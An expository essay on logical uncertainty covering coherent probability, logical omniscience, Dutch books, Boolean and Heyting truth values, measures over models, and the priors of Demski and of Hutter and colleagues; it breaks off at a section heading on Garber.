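# Representing uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts: probabilities and algebraic truth values

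## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical fact

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A standard example is the 10^100th digit of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, and a short program would print it if run for long enough. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) remarks that nobody seems able to run it that long. People therefore guess, and when asked for the chance that the digit is a 7, most say about 1/10, as they do for each of the other nine digits.

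A probability of 1/10 seems right for an unknown decimal digit of π being a 9, which is odd because nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians have not proved that π is normal in base 10 (roughly, that every digit and block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence), and a proof would only concern long-run frequencies, not this digit. Still, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that a reasoner who felt almost sure of a 9 without grounds would arouse suspicion.

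We can represent such a state of belief in more than one way. Probability theory assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1. Logicians also use truth values that need not be numbers but are elements of an algebra with operations for "and", "or" and "not". We can combine the two by assigning probabilities to the elements of the algebra. These representations treat "A and B" differently and require different amounts of computation.

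Uncertainty about a mathematical fact differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they did not see, in which case thinking will not help. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they have not worked it out. In the second case, thinking alone can and should change their mind. Mathematicians revise their estimates this way all the time. Yuan notes that, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or 1 in 230 for N near 10^100. A mathematician who then notices that N is odd doubles that probability, without having observed anything new about the world and even though N was prime or composite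 all along.

### Undecided, independent and indeterminate sentences

A sentence is *undecided* for an agent at a given time if the agent has neither proved nor refuted it by then. For example, "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7" is currently undecided for everyone, although the ordinary axioms of arithmetic settle it, because the long computation that would produce the digit is itself a proof.

A *formally independent sentence* is one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and here no agent comes into the definition. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, provided that it is in fact consistent. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, leave open the Continuum Hypothesis, on which no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. More computing time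 is no help with such sentences. (The word has nothing to do with probabilistic independence, which holds between two sentences when the probability of both is the product of their probabilities.)

If a sentence is formally independent of a set of axioms, it is undecided for an agent who reasons correctly from those axioms alone. But many undecided sentences are not independent, and for many conjectures nobody knows whether they are. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, is undecided. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite check would confirm this, so PA would refute the conjecture. Therefore, if the conjecture is independent of PA, it is true.

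That inference assumes that the conjecture is either true or false. Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, calls a sentence *bivalent* if it is objectively true or objectively false, whether or not anyone can ever find out, and he sorts philosophical positions by how wide a range of sentences they accept as bivalent. An ultrafinitist doubts that even Goldbach's conjecture restricted to numbers below 10^(10^100) is bivalent, although a finite check, far too long to carry out, would settle it. A finitist accepts that the restricted conjecture is bivalent but doubts that sentences about all natural numbers are. Others accept a wider range of sentences as bivalent, but not the Continuum Hypothesis. One such view is that there are many universes of sets, all of equal standing, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

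Levy argues that a statement's independence from ZFC does not imply that it lacks a truth value. Nobody will ever know whether Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes, but that is no reason to think that there is no fact of the matter. The independence results show only what ZFC can prove. Someone who doubts that the Continuum Hypothesis has a truth value needs a further reason, such as a doubt about whether "all sets of real numbers" is a definite enough totality to quantify over.

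These distinctions affect what a probability or truth value represents. A probability of 1/10 for a digit of π measures an agent's ignorance of a settled fact. On the many-universes view, the Continuum Hypothesis has no single truth value to be ignorant of, so a probability of 1/2 for it would need another interpretation. An intermediate truth value seems natural on this view, but algebraic truth values do not depend on it, because an element of an algebra can also represent how much an agent has established about a sentence that is either true or false.

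In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) separate two research problems that share the name "logical uncertainty". In the first, the probabilities need not be computable. It is then easy to give probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and the difficulty is in choosing probabilities for the independent sentences. In the second, which is the one they study, an algorithm with a bounded running time must assign the probabilities, and the sentences of interest are those whose truth values nobody has yet calculated.

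### Coherent probabilities and logical omniscience

Let P assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, and fix some axioms, say those of PA. Call two sentences *equivalent* if the axioms prove each from the other. Yuan gives three conditions for P to be *coherent*:

1. P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a tautology such as "A or not A".
2. If A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
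3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The more familiar law of addition follows. If A and B are incompatible, condition 3 splits "A or B" into the case where A holds, which is equivalent to A, and the case where A fails, which is equivalent to B, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). It also follows that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because "B and A" is equivalent to A and so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

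The trouble takes two lines:

- If the axioms prove A, then A is equivalent to ⊤.
- Therefore P(A) = P(⊤) = 1.

A coherent agent is certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof, a property called *logical omniscience*. Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. Then arithmetic proves that it is, and every coherent assignment gives probability 1 to "the digit is a 7" and 0 to the sentences naming the other nine digits. Assigning 1/10 to each possibility is therefore incoherent, whatever the digit is, and Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong to capture uncertainty about the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result through implication. If a claim about a digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem to I. J. Good in 1950.

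Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking took up Savage's question and stressed that the problem is general, since the theory's postulates require an agent to act on all the logical implications of what it knows.

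Giving up omniscience while keeping everything else can lead to paradox. The Alignment Forum's entry on logical uncertainty gives an example using the parity of the same digit. An agent gives probability 0.5 to "odd" and 0.5 to "even", and one of these sentences is false. In classical logic a refutable sentence implies every sentence, so the false one implies that the agent will win a billion dollars, and the agent ought to value its bet at half a billion or more. The reasoning fails because the agent does not know which sentence is false. Deriving a contradiction from "the digit is odd" requires a proof that the digit is even, and an agent with that proof would no longer give "odd" a probability of 0.5. An agent with 0.5 on each can therefore make its probabilities follow at most the implications it has found, rather than all those that hold.

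The probability axioms require more or less logical omniscience depending on how they are stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the condition that some sentences get probability 1. It may cover only the tautologies of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. Vickers's *Logic, Probability, and Coherence* (2001) allows any notion T of necessity. A T-probability gives 1 to every T-necessary sentence and is additive over T-incompatible sentences. If T covers only tautologies, an agent can be uncertain about the digit of π, because a statement of its value is not a tautology. But the agent must still be certain of every tautology, and tautologies can be hard to recognize. A truth table for a formula with forty sentence letters has more than a trillion rows.

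### Truth values in an algebra

Truth values can be sets instead of numbers. For example, we can divide the possible digits into three groups, low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 9). The truth value of a sentence about the digit is then the set of groups the digit might be in if the sentence is true. There are eight such sets. In the diagram, L, M and H stand for the groups, and a line runs upward from each set to every set that adds one group to it.

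```
              {L,M,H}
             /   |   \
            /    |    \
        {L,M}  {L,H}  {M,H}
          |  \ /   \ /  |
          |   X     X   |
          |  / \   / \  |
         {L}    {M}    {H}
            \    |    /
             \   |   /
              (empty)
```

If A is "the digit is at least 4" and B is "the digit is at most 6", then the value of A is {M,H} and the value of B is {L,M}. The *meet* of two elements is their greatest lower bound, the greatest element that is less than or equal to both. For sets, this is the overlap, here {M}. The *join* is the least upper bound, which for sets is the union, here {L,M,H}. The value of "not A" is everything outside the value of A, here {L}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* defines meet and join in general by the same bounds, without mentioning sets.

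A *Boolean algebra* is any collection of elements with a meet, a join and a complement that obey the laws of classical logic. In particular the join of an element and its complement is always the top element, as {M,H} and {L} together make up {L,M,H}. The smallest interesting example has just two elements, true and false. A *valuation* is a map from sentences to the elements of an algebra. (A Heyting algebra is a more general structure that obeys intuitionistic logic, and there the value of "A or not A" may fall short of the top.)

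Unlike points on a number line, some pairs of values in the diagram cannot be ranked. For example, {M,H} and {L,M} are not comparable because neither contains the other. A valuation can therefore give two sentences values short of full truth without making the two values comparable.

### Three demands on "and"

If each digit has probability 1/10, the low group has probability 0.4 and the middle and high groups have 0.3 each, so P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A and B) = 0.3. Whether this assignment preserves conjunction depends on which of three requirements is meant.

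The weakest demand is the *conjunction bounds*:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Every coherent assignment satisfies these bounds. By condition 3, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). No probability is negative, so P(A and B) is at most P(A), and by the same argument it is at most P(B). For the lower bound, "A and not B" implies "not B", so its probability is at most 1 − P(B). P(A and B) is therefore at least P(A) − (1 − P(B)), which equals P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it is also at least 0.

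The probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B". If A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.7, the probability of the conjunction can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. In the digit example it is 0.3, the minimum, because "A or B" is certain. It would be 0.42 if A and B were independent, and 0.6 if A implied B.

*Meet preservation* requires the value of "A and B" to be the meet of the value of A and the value of B. The valuation into sets satisfies this requirement, since {M} is the intersection of {M,H} and {L,M}. The probabilities do not satisfy it. In the algebra of numbers from 0 to 1, the meet of two numbers is the smaller one, so "A and B" would have to get 0.6, but it gets 0.3. This is not an error in the digit example, because the probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B overlap, which the numbers 0.6 and 0.7 don't determine.

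*Conjunction closure* is the requirement that anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". It applies to belief that does not come in degrees. An agent that believes exactly the sentences to which it gives a probability above one half can violate it. Such an agent believes that the digit is at least 4 and that it is at most 6, but does not believe that it is 4, 5 or 6, even though its probabilities respect the conjunction bounds. An agent that believes only what it has proved can satisfy closure by adding one more step, since a proof of A followed by a proof of B is very nearly a proof of both.

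The complaint that probability "does not respect conjunction" is therefore correct in two senses. Probability does not preserve meets, and belief defined as probability above a threshold is not closed under conjunction. However, probability does respect the bounds on conjunctions.

### A Dutch book

The traditional argument for caring about the bounds is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats the agent's probability for a sentence as the price at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at these prices, that together lose the agent money in every case that counts as possible.

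Suppose the agent's prices are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for "A and B". The last price is below the lower bound of 0.3. A bettor sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from it a ticket on "A and B". The bettor receives 1.3 and pays 0.2, which leaves 1.1 before any ticket is settled.

| Case | Bettor owes on A | Bettor owes on B | Bettor collects on "A and B" | Net debt | Bettor's gain |
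|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The net debt is never more than 1, so the bettor gains at least 0.1, the difference between the price of 0.2 and the lower bound of 0.3. The bettor can exploit a price above the upper bound just as easily. If the agent asks 0.6 for A and offers 0.65 for "A and B", the bettor buys the ticket on A and sells the ticket on "A and B". The ticket on A pays out whenever the other does, so the bettor keeps at least 0.05.

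In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices obey the probability axioms. But both results depend on which cases count as possible. If all ten digits count, nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent who prices a ticket on each digit at 0.1. If only the cases that arithmetic allows count, one digit is left, and a bettor who has computed it can buy that ticket for 0.1 and gain 0.9 without risk. Following the philosopher Ellery Eells, Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that on de Finetti's formulation, a bettor needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks to guarantee the agent a loss. It is disputed whether such a loss reveals a fault in the agent or only that the agent hasn't had time to work something out.

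### The main positions

The oldest proposal requires full coherence. As an idealisation, it assumes that the agent knows every theorem, and it spreads probability over the sentences the axioms leave undecided. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) traces this approach to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, and describes coherence as a generalisation of consistency from sets of sentences to probabilities. Those who follow Hacking weaken coherence so that an implication constrains the agent only once the agent has found it. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a computable procedure that revises its prices for sentences day by day and becomes coherent in the limit. The only bettors it rules out are those who use efficient strategies and make unbounded profits at bounded risk. The algebraic position gives each sentence a value in a Heyting algebra to record what has been established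 so far, and requires the assignment to preserve meets instead of satisfying numerical bounds. A mixed position puts a probability measure on the algebra. Brian Weatherson's intuitionistic probability is close to this, with axioms built on intuitionistic logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books reports that it has its own Dutch book argument.

These descriptions don't settle what a program could calculate. That question is hardest for sentences about all numbers or about some number. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), a study of the limits of computable inductive logic, discusses a condition of Gaifman's on which the probability that some number has a property is the least upper bound of the probabilities that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The condition is natural if the numbers are the only objects under discussion, but an agent that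 checks them one by one never finishes.

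## Coherent probabilities: a measure over complete theories

Assigning probability 1/2 to every sentence that a set of axioms neither proves nor refutes fails when we apply the rule to several sentences at once. The rule seems fair for a single sentence, because nothing in the axioms favours the sentence over its negation and more computing will not help. The problem appears in ZFC, which does not settle how many real numbers there are. The set of real numbers could have the smallest uncountable size (the Continuum Hypothesis), the second smallest or the third smallest. Each of these three answers is independent of ZFC, and at most one of them is true. If each has probability 1/2, then "one of the three is true" must have probability 3/2.

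Assigning 1/2 to every sentence independent of the axioms can lead to incoherence with just two sentences, A and B. Suppose that A, B and "A and B" are all independent, so each gets 1/2. By the third condition for coherence, "A and not B" gets P(A) − P(A and B) = 0, and "B and not A" also gets 0. The agent is therefore certain that A and B have the same truth value. But for many such pairs, the axioms don't settle whether they do, so the rule requires probability 1/2 for a sentence that must already have probability 1.

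An agent therefore cannot choose the probabilities of independent sentences one at a time. Logicians showed in the 1960s that every coherent assignment is an average over the consistent ways of completing the axioms, which is why its probabilities do not conflict.

### The representation theorem

A structure is a collection of objects together with a meaning for each symbol of the language, and a *model* of some axioms is a structure in which they are all true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the axioms prove a sentence exactly when it is true in every model, so an independent sentence is true in some models and false in others. By the representation theorem, if P gives every axiom probability 1, then P is coherent if and only if there is a probability measure on the models such that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the measure of the set of models in which A is true. Yuan describes P(A) as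 the probability that A is true in a random model.

Yuan believes the theorem is due to Gaifman, whose *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) began the theory. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues build on that theory in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Scott and Krauss developed the theory for infinitary logic, which allows infinitely long sentences, in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966). In *Algebraic Logic and the Foundation of Probability* (1964), Fenstad proved a version of the theorem that also covers formulas with free variables, such as "x is even". In this version, a formula's probability is the average, over models, of the probability that an object in the model satisfies the formula.

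One direction of the proof is short. Let M(A) be the set of models in which A is true, and let P(A) be the measure of M(A). A tautology is true in every model, so its probability is 1. Equivalent sentences are true in the same models, so they have the same probability. M(A) splits into the disjoint sets M(A and B) and M(A and not B), so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The other direction starts from a coherent P and has to produce the measure.

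1. Give M(A) the measure P(A). Two sentences may pick out the same set of models, but then they are equivalent and coherence gives them the same probability, so no set gets two different measures.
2. If M(A) and M(B) do not overlap, A and B are incompatible, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The measure therefore adds over finitely many sets.
3. It must also add over infinitely many sets. For this it is enough that whenever the sets M(A₁), M(A₂), … each contain the next and have no model in common, their measures shrink to 0. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite part of a collection of sentences has a model, so does the whole collection. If none of the sets were empty, the sentences A₁, A₂, … would therefore share a model. So one of the sets must be empty, and all later ones have measure 0.
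4. If the language is countable, Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, extends this measure in exactly one way to every set that countable operations can build from the sets M(A).

The third step is the surprising one because it derives infinite additivity from an assumption about finitely many sentences at a time. Łoś had assumed a continuity condition for this step, and Fenstad considers the compactness argument an improvement on Łoś's work.

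We can state the theorem without models by putting the measure on completions of the axioms. The sentences true in a model form a completion, every completion has a model, and two models with the same completion agree on every sentence. Hutter and colleagues picture this as a tree built from a list of all the sentences of the language. The root has weight 1. At level n, each node divides its weight between the nth sentence and its negation, and a node gets weight 0 if the sentences on the path to it are contradictory. An infinite path through consistent nodes is a completion. Every coherent assignment corresponds to such a division of weight, and vice versa.

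The best argument for full coherence rests on this theorem. If some premises together imply B, then B is false only in models where at least one premise is false. Since a coherent probability is an average over models, the probability that B is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. A conclusion drawn from ten premises with probability 0.99 each therefore has probability at least 0.9, and a conclusion drawn from premises with probability 1 has probability 1, as in ordinary logic. An incoherent assignment does not match any mixture of models of the axioms. Fenstad combines the theorem with the betting argument and concludes that a function on sentences is a probability exactly when no set of bets at its prices loses in every model.

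This approach is compatible with ordinary probability theory. Gaifman and Snir (1982) call the models "worlds" and point out that probabilities of sentences are also measures on sets of worlds, as the usual axioms require. The language adds structure by distinguishing, for example, between sentences with and without quantifiers.

### An example from set theory

Let C be the Continuum Hypothesis and S be Suslin's hypothesis. The real line has no endpoints and no gaps, there is a point between any two points, and any collection of non-overlapping intervals on it is countable. S is the claim that every ordered set with these properties is a copy of the real line.

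If ZFC is consistent, it is consistent with all four combinations of truth values for C and S. Set theorists had proved this by about the early 1970s, partly with forcing, Paul Cohen's technique for enlarging a model of set theory. The weights in the table are invented for the example.

| Combination | Weight | A model in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| C and S | 0.1 | a forcing model due to Ronald Jensen |
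| C, not S | 0.3 | Gödel's constructible universe, where Jensen showed that S fails |
| not C, S | 0.4 | the forcing model of Robert Solovay and Stanley Tennenbaum |
| neither | 0.2 | a model to which forcing has added enough new real numbers |

Adding the rows gives P(C) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and P(S) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. C and S are not probabilistically independent, because the probability of "C and S" is 0.1 rather than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. An agent that comes to accept C drops the two rows in which C is false and rescales the others, which gives P(S given C) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it rejects C instead, the probability of S rises to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

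These four weights do not determine a probability for every sentence of set theory. Hutter and colleagues prove that finitely many probabilities extend to a coherent assignment exactly when the combinations can be given non-negative weights that sum to 1, produce the given probabilities, and are 0 for every inconsistent combination. Here any four non-negative weights that sum to 1 would do. But if someone derived "not S" from C in ZFC, the weight of 0.1 on the first row would have been incoherent all along.

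### Demski's random theories

Many measures satisfy the theorem, including one that puts all its weight on a single completion. To learn, an agent needs a starting assignment, or *prior*, that leaves more possibilities open. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) obtains one by building a theory at random.

1. Generate a random sentence by choosing each grammatical element with a fixed probability, so that any particular long sentence tends to be rare.
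2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts the sentences kept so far, and otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat without end.

The prior probability of A is the probability that A is eventually kept. In workshop notes, Hahn describes a version in which the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length), so each extra symbol halves that chance.

The sentences kept form a completion with probability 1. As long as a sentence A is consistent with those already kept, every draw has the same positive chance of producing A, so either A eventually comes up or the process first keeps something that rules it out. In the second case, "not A" follows from the sentences kept, so no later sentence can rule it out and it eventually comes up. The process therefore defines a measure over completions, and the prior is coherent. Demski checks coherence directly from the probability axioms. For example, a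 provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set, so the process is certain to keep it eventually.

A toy version shows how the choice of sentences affects the result. The process starts from ZFC and can draw only C, "not C", S and "not S", all equally likely. Each of the four combinations then has probability 1/4. Adding a fifth, equally likely sentence, "C and S are not both true", lowers the probability of "C and S" to 2/15, or about 0.13. The process must first draw C or S, which has probability 2/5. Three sentences can then decide whether the other is true, and only one of them makes it true, which gives 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15. Demski's prior works in the same way on a larger scale, so it is sensitive to what a language can express briefly.

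The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version by Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague, in which the process draws programs that print sentences instead of drawing the sentences themselves. This resembles Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction that feeds random input to a universal computer. A second post, *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, argues that despite this resemblance the prior does not predict empirical data as well, but the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap at the end.

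### The Gaifman condition

Under Demski's prior, the probability of a general claim does not approach 1 as an agent sees more and more true instances of it. He remarks that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in some cases.

The difficulty arises because models can contain objects without names. For example, the consistency of PA can be stated as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". If PA is consistent, it proves every instance of this claim, such as that 0 does not code such a proof and that 1 does not. A coherent assignment based on PA therefore gives each instance probability 1. But the general claim is independent of PA, so Demski's process may keep its negation. The resulting theory is consistent, and in its models a proof of 0 = 1 is coded by a *nonstandard number*, an object other than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

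The *Gaifman condition*, introduced above for claims that some number has a property, rules this out by tying the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of its instances:

P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n → ∞.

In the example, the right-hand side is 1, so the consistency of PA must also have probability 1. Hutter and colleagues prove that, for a countable language, the condition holds exactly when the set of *non-separating* models has measure 0. In a *separating* model, whenever something has a property, the language has a name for at least one thing with that property.

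The condition is attractive because it lets an agent learn general laws from their instances. A general claim implies all its instances, so by the definition of conditional probability

P(all φ given φ(0), …, φ(n)) = P(all φ) / P(φ(0) and … and φ(n)).

The ratio approaches 1 exactly when P(all φ) is positive and the denominator approaches P(all φ). Suppose the general claim starts with probability 0.2. Once the denominator has fallen to 0.21, the agent is about 95% confident of the claim. But if 0.05 of the measure lies on models whose only counterexamples are nonstandard, the denominator never falls below 0.25, and confidence never exceeds 0.8, however many instances the agent checks.

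A positive starting probability matters just as much. Hutter and colleagues show this with a coherent relative of the 1/2 rule. Let B(i) be "raven number i is black", and suppose that the B(i) are independent and each has probability 1/2. This assignment is coherent, but however many black ravens an agent using it has seen, it still gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black. The probability that the next m ravens are all black is (1/2)^m, which tends to 0 as m grows, so the agent remains certain that some raven is not black.

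A probability assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives the axioms of PA probability 1 must give every arithmetical truth probability 1, so no program can compute it.

### The prior of Hutter and colleagues

Hutter and colleagues look for a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition and is also *non-dogmatic*, Gaifman and Snir's term for a prior that gives positive probability to every sentence that could be true. Conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability of 0, so an agent that starts at 0 for a true sentence will never come to believe it that way.

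The two demands conflict if "could turn out to be true" means "has a model". For example, in a language whose only name for an object is *a*, the sentence "*a* has property p, but something does not" has models, but in each of them, whatever lacks p has no name. The Gaifman condition therefore requires the sentence to have probability 0. To avoid this conflict, Hutter and colleagues ask for a positive probability only when a sentence has a separating model. Their construction has four steps and works for any countable language.

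1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. For the ith sentence on the list, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they sum to 1.
4. Let P(A) be the total weight of the chosen models in which A is true.

P is coherent because it is a measure on models. It satisfies the Gaifman condition because every chosen model is separating, and it is non-dogmatic because the ith sentence has a probability of at least 1/(i(i + 1)). Hutter and colleagues also prove that a coherent assignment can confirm every general claim that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and is non-dogmatic. The construction proves that good priors exist but doesn't provide a usable one, because it doesn't specify which models to choose and no algorithm can compile the list. The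 order of the list is also arbitrary, and the probabilities depend on it.

The agent also needs a rule for adjusting the prior to fit opinions it already holds. Suppose it has settled on P(C) = 0.4 and P(S) = 0.5 but has no view about "C and S". The conjunction bounds allow any probability from 0 to 0.4. Hutter and colleagues choose the assignment that fits the agent's opinions and departs least from the prior, as measured by *relative entropy*. If the prior gives the combinations the weights qᵢ and the new assignment gives them pᵢ, the relative entropy is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. For assignments to all sentences, they take the limit of this sum over finer and finer combinations.

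Minimising it rescales the prior separately within each combination, leaving the proportions there unchanged. With a prior of 1/4 on each combination, the result is 0.2 for "C and S", 0.2 for "C, not S", 0.3 for "not C, S" and 0.3 for "neither". The product rule therefore holds by default if the agent's prior does not connect the two hypotheses. The 0.1 in the earlier table reflects a further opinion that C counts against S. If the agent gives all its fixed sentences probability 1, as with axioms, the method reduces to conditioning the prior on them.

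### Theorems leave no room for doubt

A coherent agent can be unsure of a sentence only if its truth value varies from model to model. The 10^100th digit of π is the same in every model, so no coherent prior can express doubt about it. Yuan describes a coherent assignment based on PA as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. An agent that comes to believe PA is consistent can condition on that belief, which excludes the models in which PA is inconsistent. But proving a theorem never changes a coherent agent's probabilities, because the theorem already had probability 1.

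Coherent probabilities are very different from a mathematician's uncertainty, as Goldbach's conjecture shows. Suppose a coherent assignment based on PA gives the conjecture probability 0.9. Then PA can neither prove nor refute it, since otherwise its probability would be 1 or 0. The conjecture must then be true, because PA would refute it if it were false. So a proof that the assignment is coherent would also prove Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician who is 90% confident because computers have checked many even numbers has no such proof.

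Demski uses an example from Gaifman. The 17th-century French mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and no one proved him wrong for more than two centuries. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this belief implied that 0 = 1. Because 2^67 − 1 is composite in every model of arithmetic, every coherent assignment gives probability 0 to the claim that it is prime. No coherent assignment can therefore represent Mersenne's belief, or the uncertainty of a contemporary who thought the question was open.

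Demski sees some promise in approximations to his prior that search for contradictions only for a limited time. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in that time, the approximation treats the theorem like an unprovable sentence, whose probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of a general claim would then tend to rise as the agent verifies more of its instances, although Demski says he cannot make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

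## Probabilities for a reasoner who has not drawn every consequence

A fully coherent agent must be certain whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, because full coherence is defined over only the cases that the axioms allow. A weaker form of coherence is defined over the cases that the agent has not yet ruled out. Under this weaker form, Mersenne's contemporaries could be unsure about the number and still be coherent relative to what they had worked out.

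The statistician I. J. Good, who had recognised the problem by 1950, let an agent's probabilities change through thinking alone. In chess, for example, the rules already determine whether a position is won with best play, but a player who looks two moves further ahead may raise their probability that it is won from 0.5 to 0.8. Good called these probabilities "evolving" and later preferred "dynamic". Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, knew of no systematic account by Good but drew a rule from his remarks. Under this rule, an agent that discovers that A implies B sets P(B given A) to 1, then adjusts its other probabilities until they are as coherent as its knowledge of logic permits.

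In 1967, Hacking proposed that a case is possible for a person who does not know it to be false, with "know" in its everyday sense. Someone can know A, know "if A then B", and be able to use modus ponens (the rule that leads from these two to B), yet not know B because they have never put the two together. Hacking changes the probability axioms to match, so that a theorem must have probability 1 only if the person knows that it is a theorem, and P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B) only if the person knows that A and B are incompatible.

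Garber worried that coherence relative to a person's knowledge would keep too little of the mathematics of probability and bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory. Personal probabilism, a more recent development of Hacking's idea, keeps more of the mathematics. It starts from a set of *personally possible worlds*, the assignments of true and false that the agent's reasoning has not yet excluded, and requires the agent's probabilities to be an average over them. Ordinary conditioning can then describe learning by calculation. Suppose an agent is filling in the truth table of a formula with two sentence letters. The table has four rows, so there are sixteen possible final columns, and only one of them makes the formula a tautology. If the agent gives the sixteen equal weight, its probability that the formula is a tautology starts at 1/16 and doubles with every T it writes down,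 reaching 1 after the fourth.

The usual arguments for the probability axioms also support this weaker norm. In one of them, inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). An agent that gives probability 0.1 to each of the ten possible values of an unknown digit of π has an inaccuracy of 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90, whichever value is correct. If only the true value counts as possible, giving it probability 1 and the others 0 is more accurate in every possible case. If all ten values count as possible, no other assignment is more accurate in all ten cases, because 0.1 on each value gives the lowest average inaccuracy.

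### Learning Fermat's little theorem

Let n be an odd number near 5 × 10^8, and let q be "n is prime". Let p be "n passes the Fermat test to base 2", which means that 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Fermat's little theorem implies that every odd prime passes. Some composite numbers also pass, and the smallest is 341 = 11 × 31.

An agent that has never heard of the theorem gives q probability 0.1, a sensible figure for an odd number of this size. It gives p probability 0.3 and, because it sees no connection between them, treats p and q as probabilistically independent. It then learns that q implies p and conditions on "not q, or p", which rules out the second row of the table.

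| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| q and p | 0.03 | 0.032 |
| q and not p | 0.07 | 0 |
| not q and p | 0.27 | 0.290 |
| neither | 0.63 | 0.677 |

The probability that n is prime falls from 0.1 to 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032. Something similar happens with any implication. If x is the probability of "q and not p", then

P(q given that q implies p) = (P(q) − x) / (1 − x).

Before the agent learns the implication, the fraction is P(q)/1. Learning it subtracts x from the top and bottom, which makes any fraction below 1 smaller. The probability of q therefore falls unless q already had probability 1 or x is 0, meaning the agent was already certain of the implication.

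This looks wrong because Fermat's theorem is about all odd primes and gives no reason to think that n is not one of them. Mathematicians do not become more doubtful that a number is prime when they hear of a new primality test. Stranger still, if n then passes the test, the probability of q only returns to its original value, 0.03/0.30 = 0.1. Since p already implies "not q, or p", learning the theorem and then p has the same effect as learning p alone, and the agent had treated p as irrelevant to q. Worse, someone who chooses which true implications the agent learns can lower its probability for q repeatedly.

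Good's rule allows a better response. The agent has to make P(p given q) equal to 1, and it can do so by moving the 0.07 from "q and not p" to "q and p". P(q) then stays at 0.1 and P(p) rises to 0.37. If n then passes the test, the probability that it is prime rises to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27, which is how evidence from a test ought to work. But Garber points out that the rule equally permits lowering P(q) to 0.03, or raising both P(q) and P(q and p) to some higher figure. The rule therefore doesn't determine, in general, how an implication should affect the probability of the sentence that implies the other.

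### Garber's new atom

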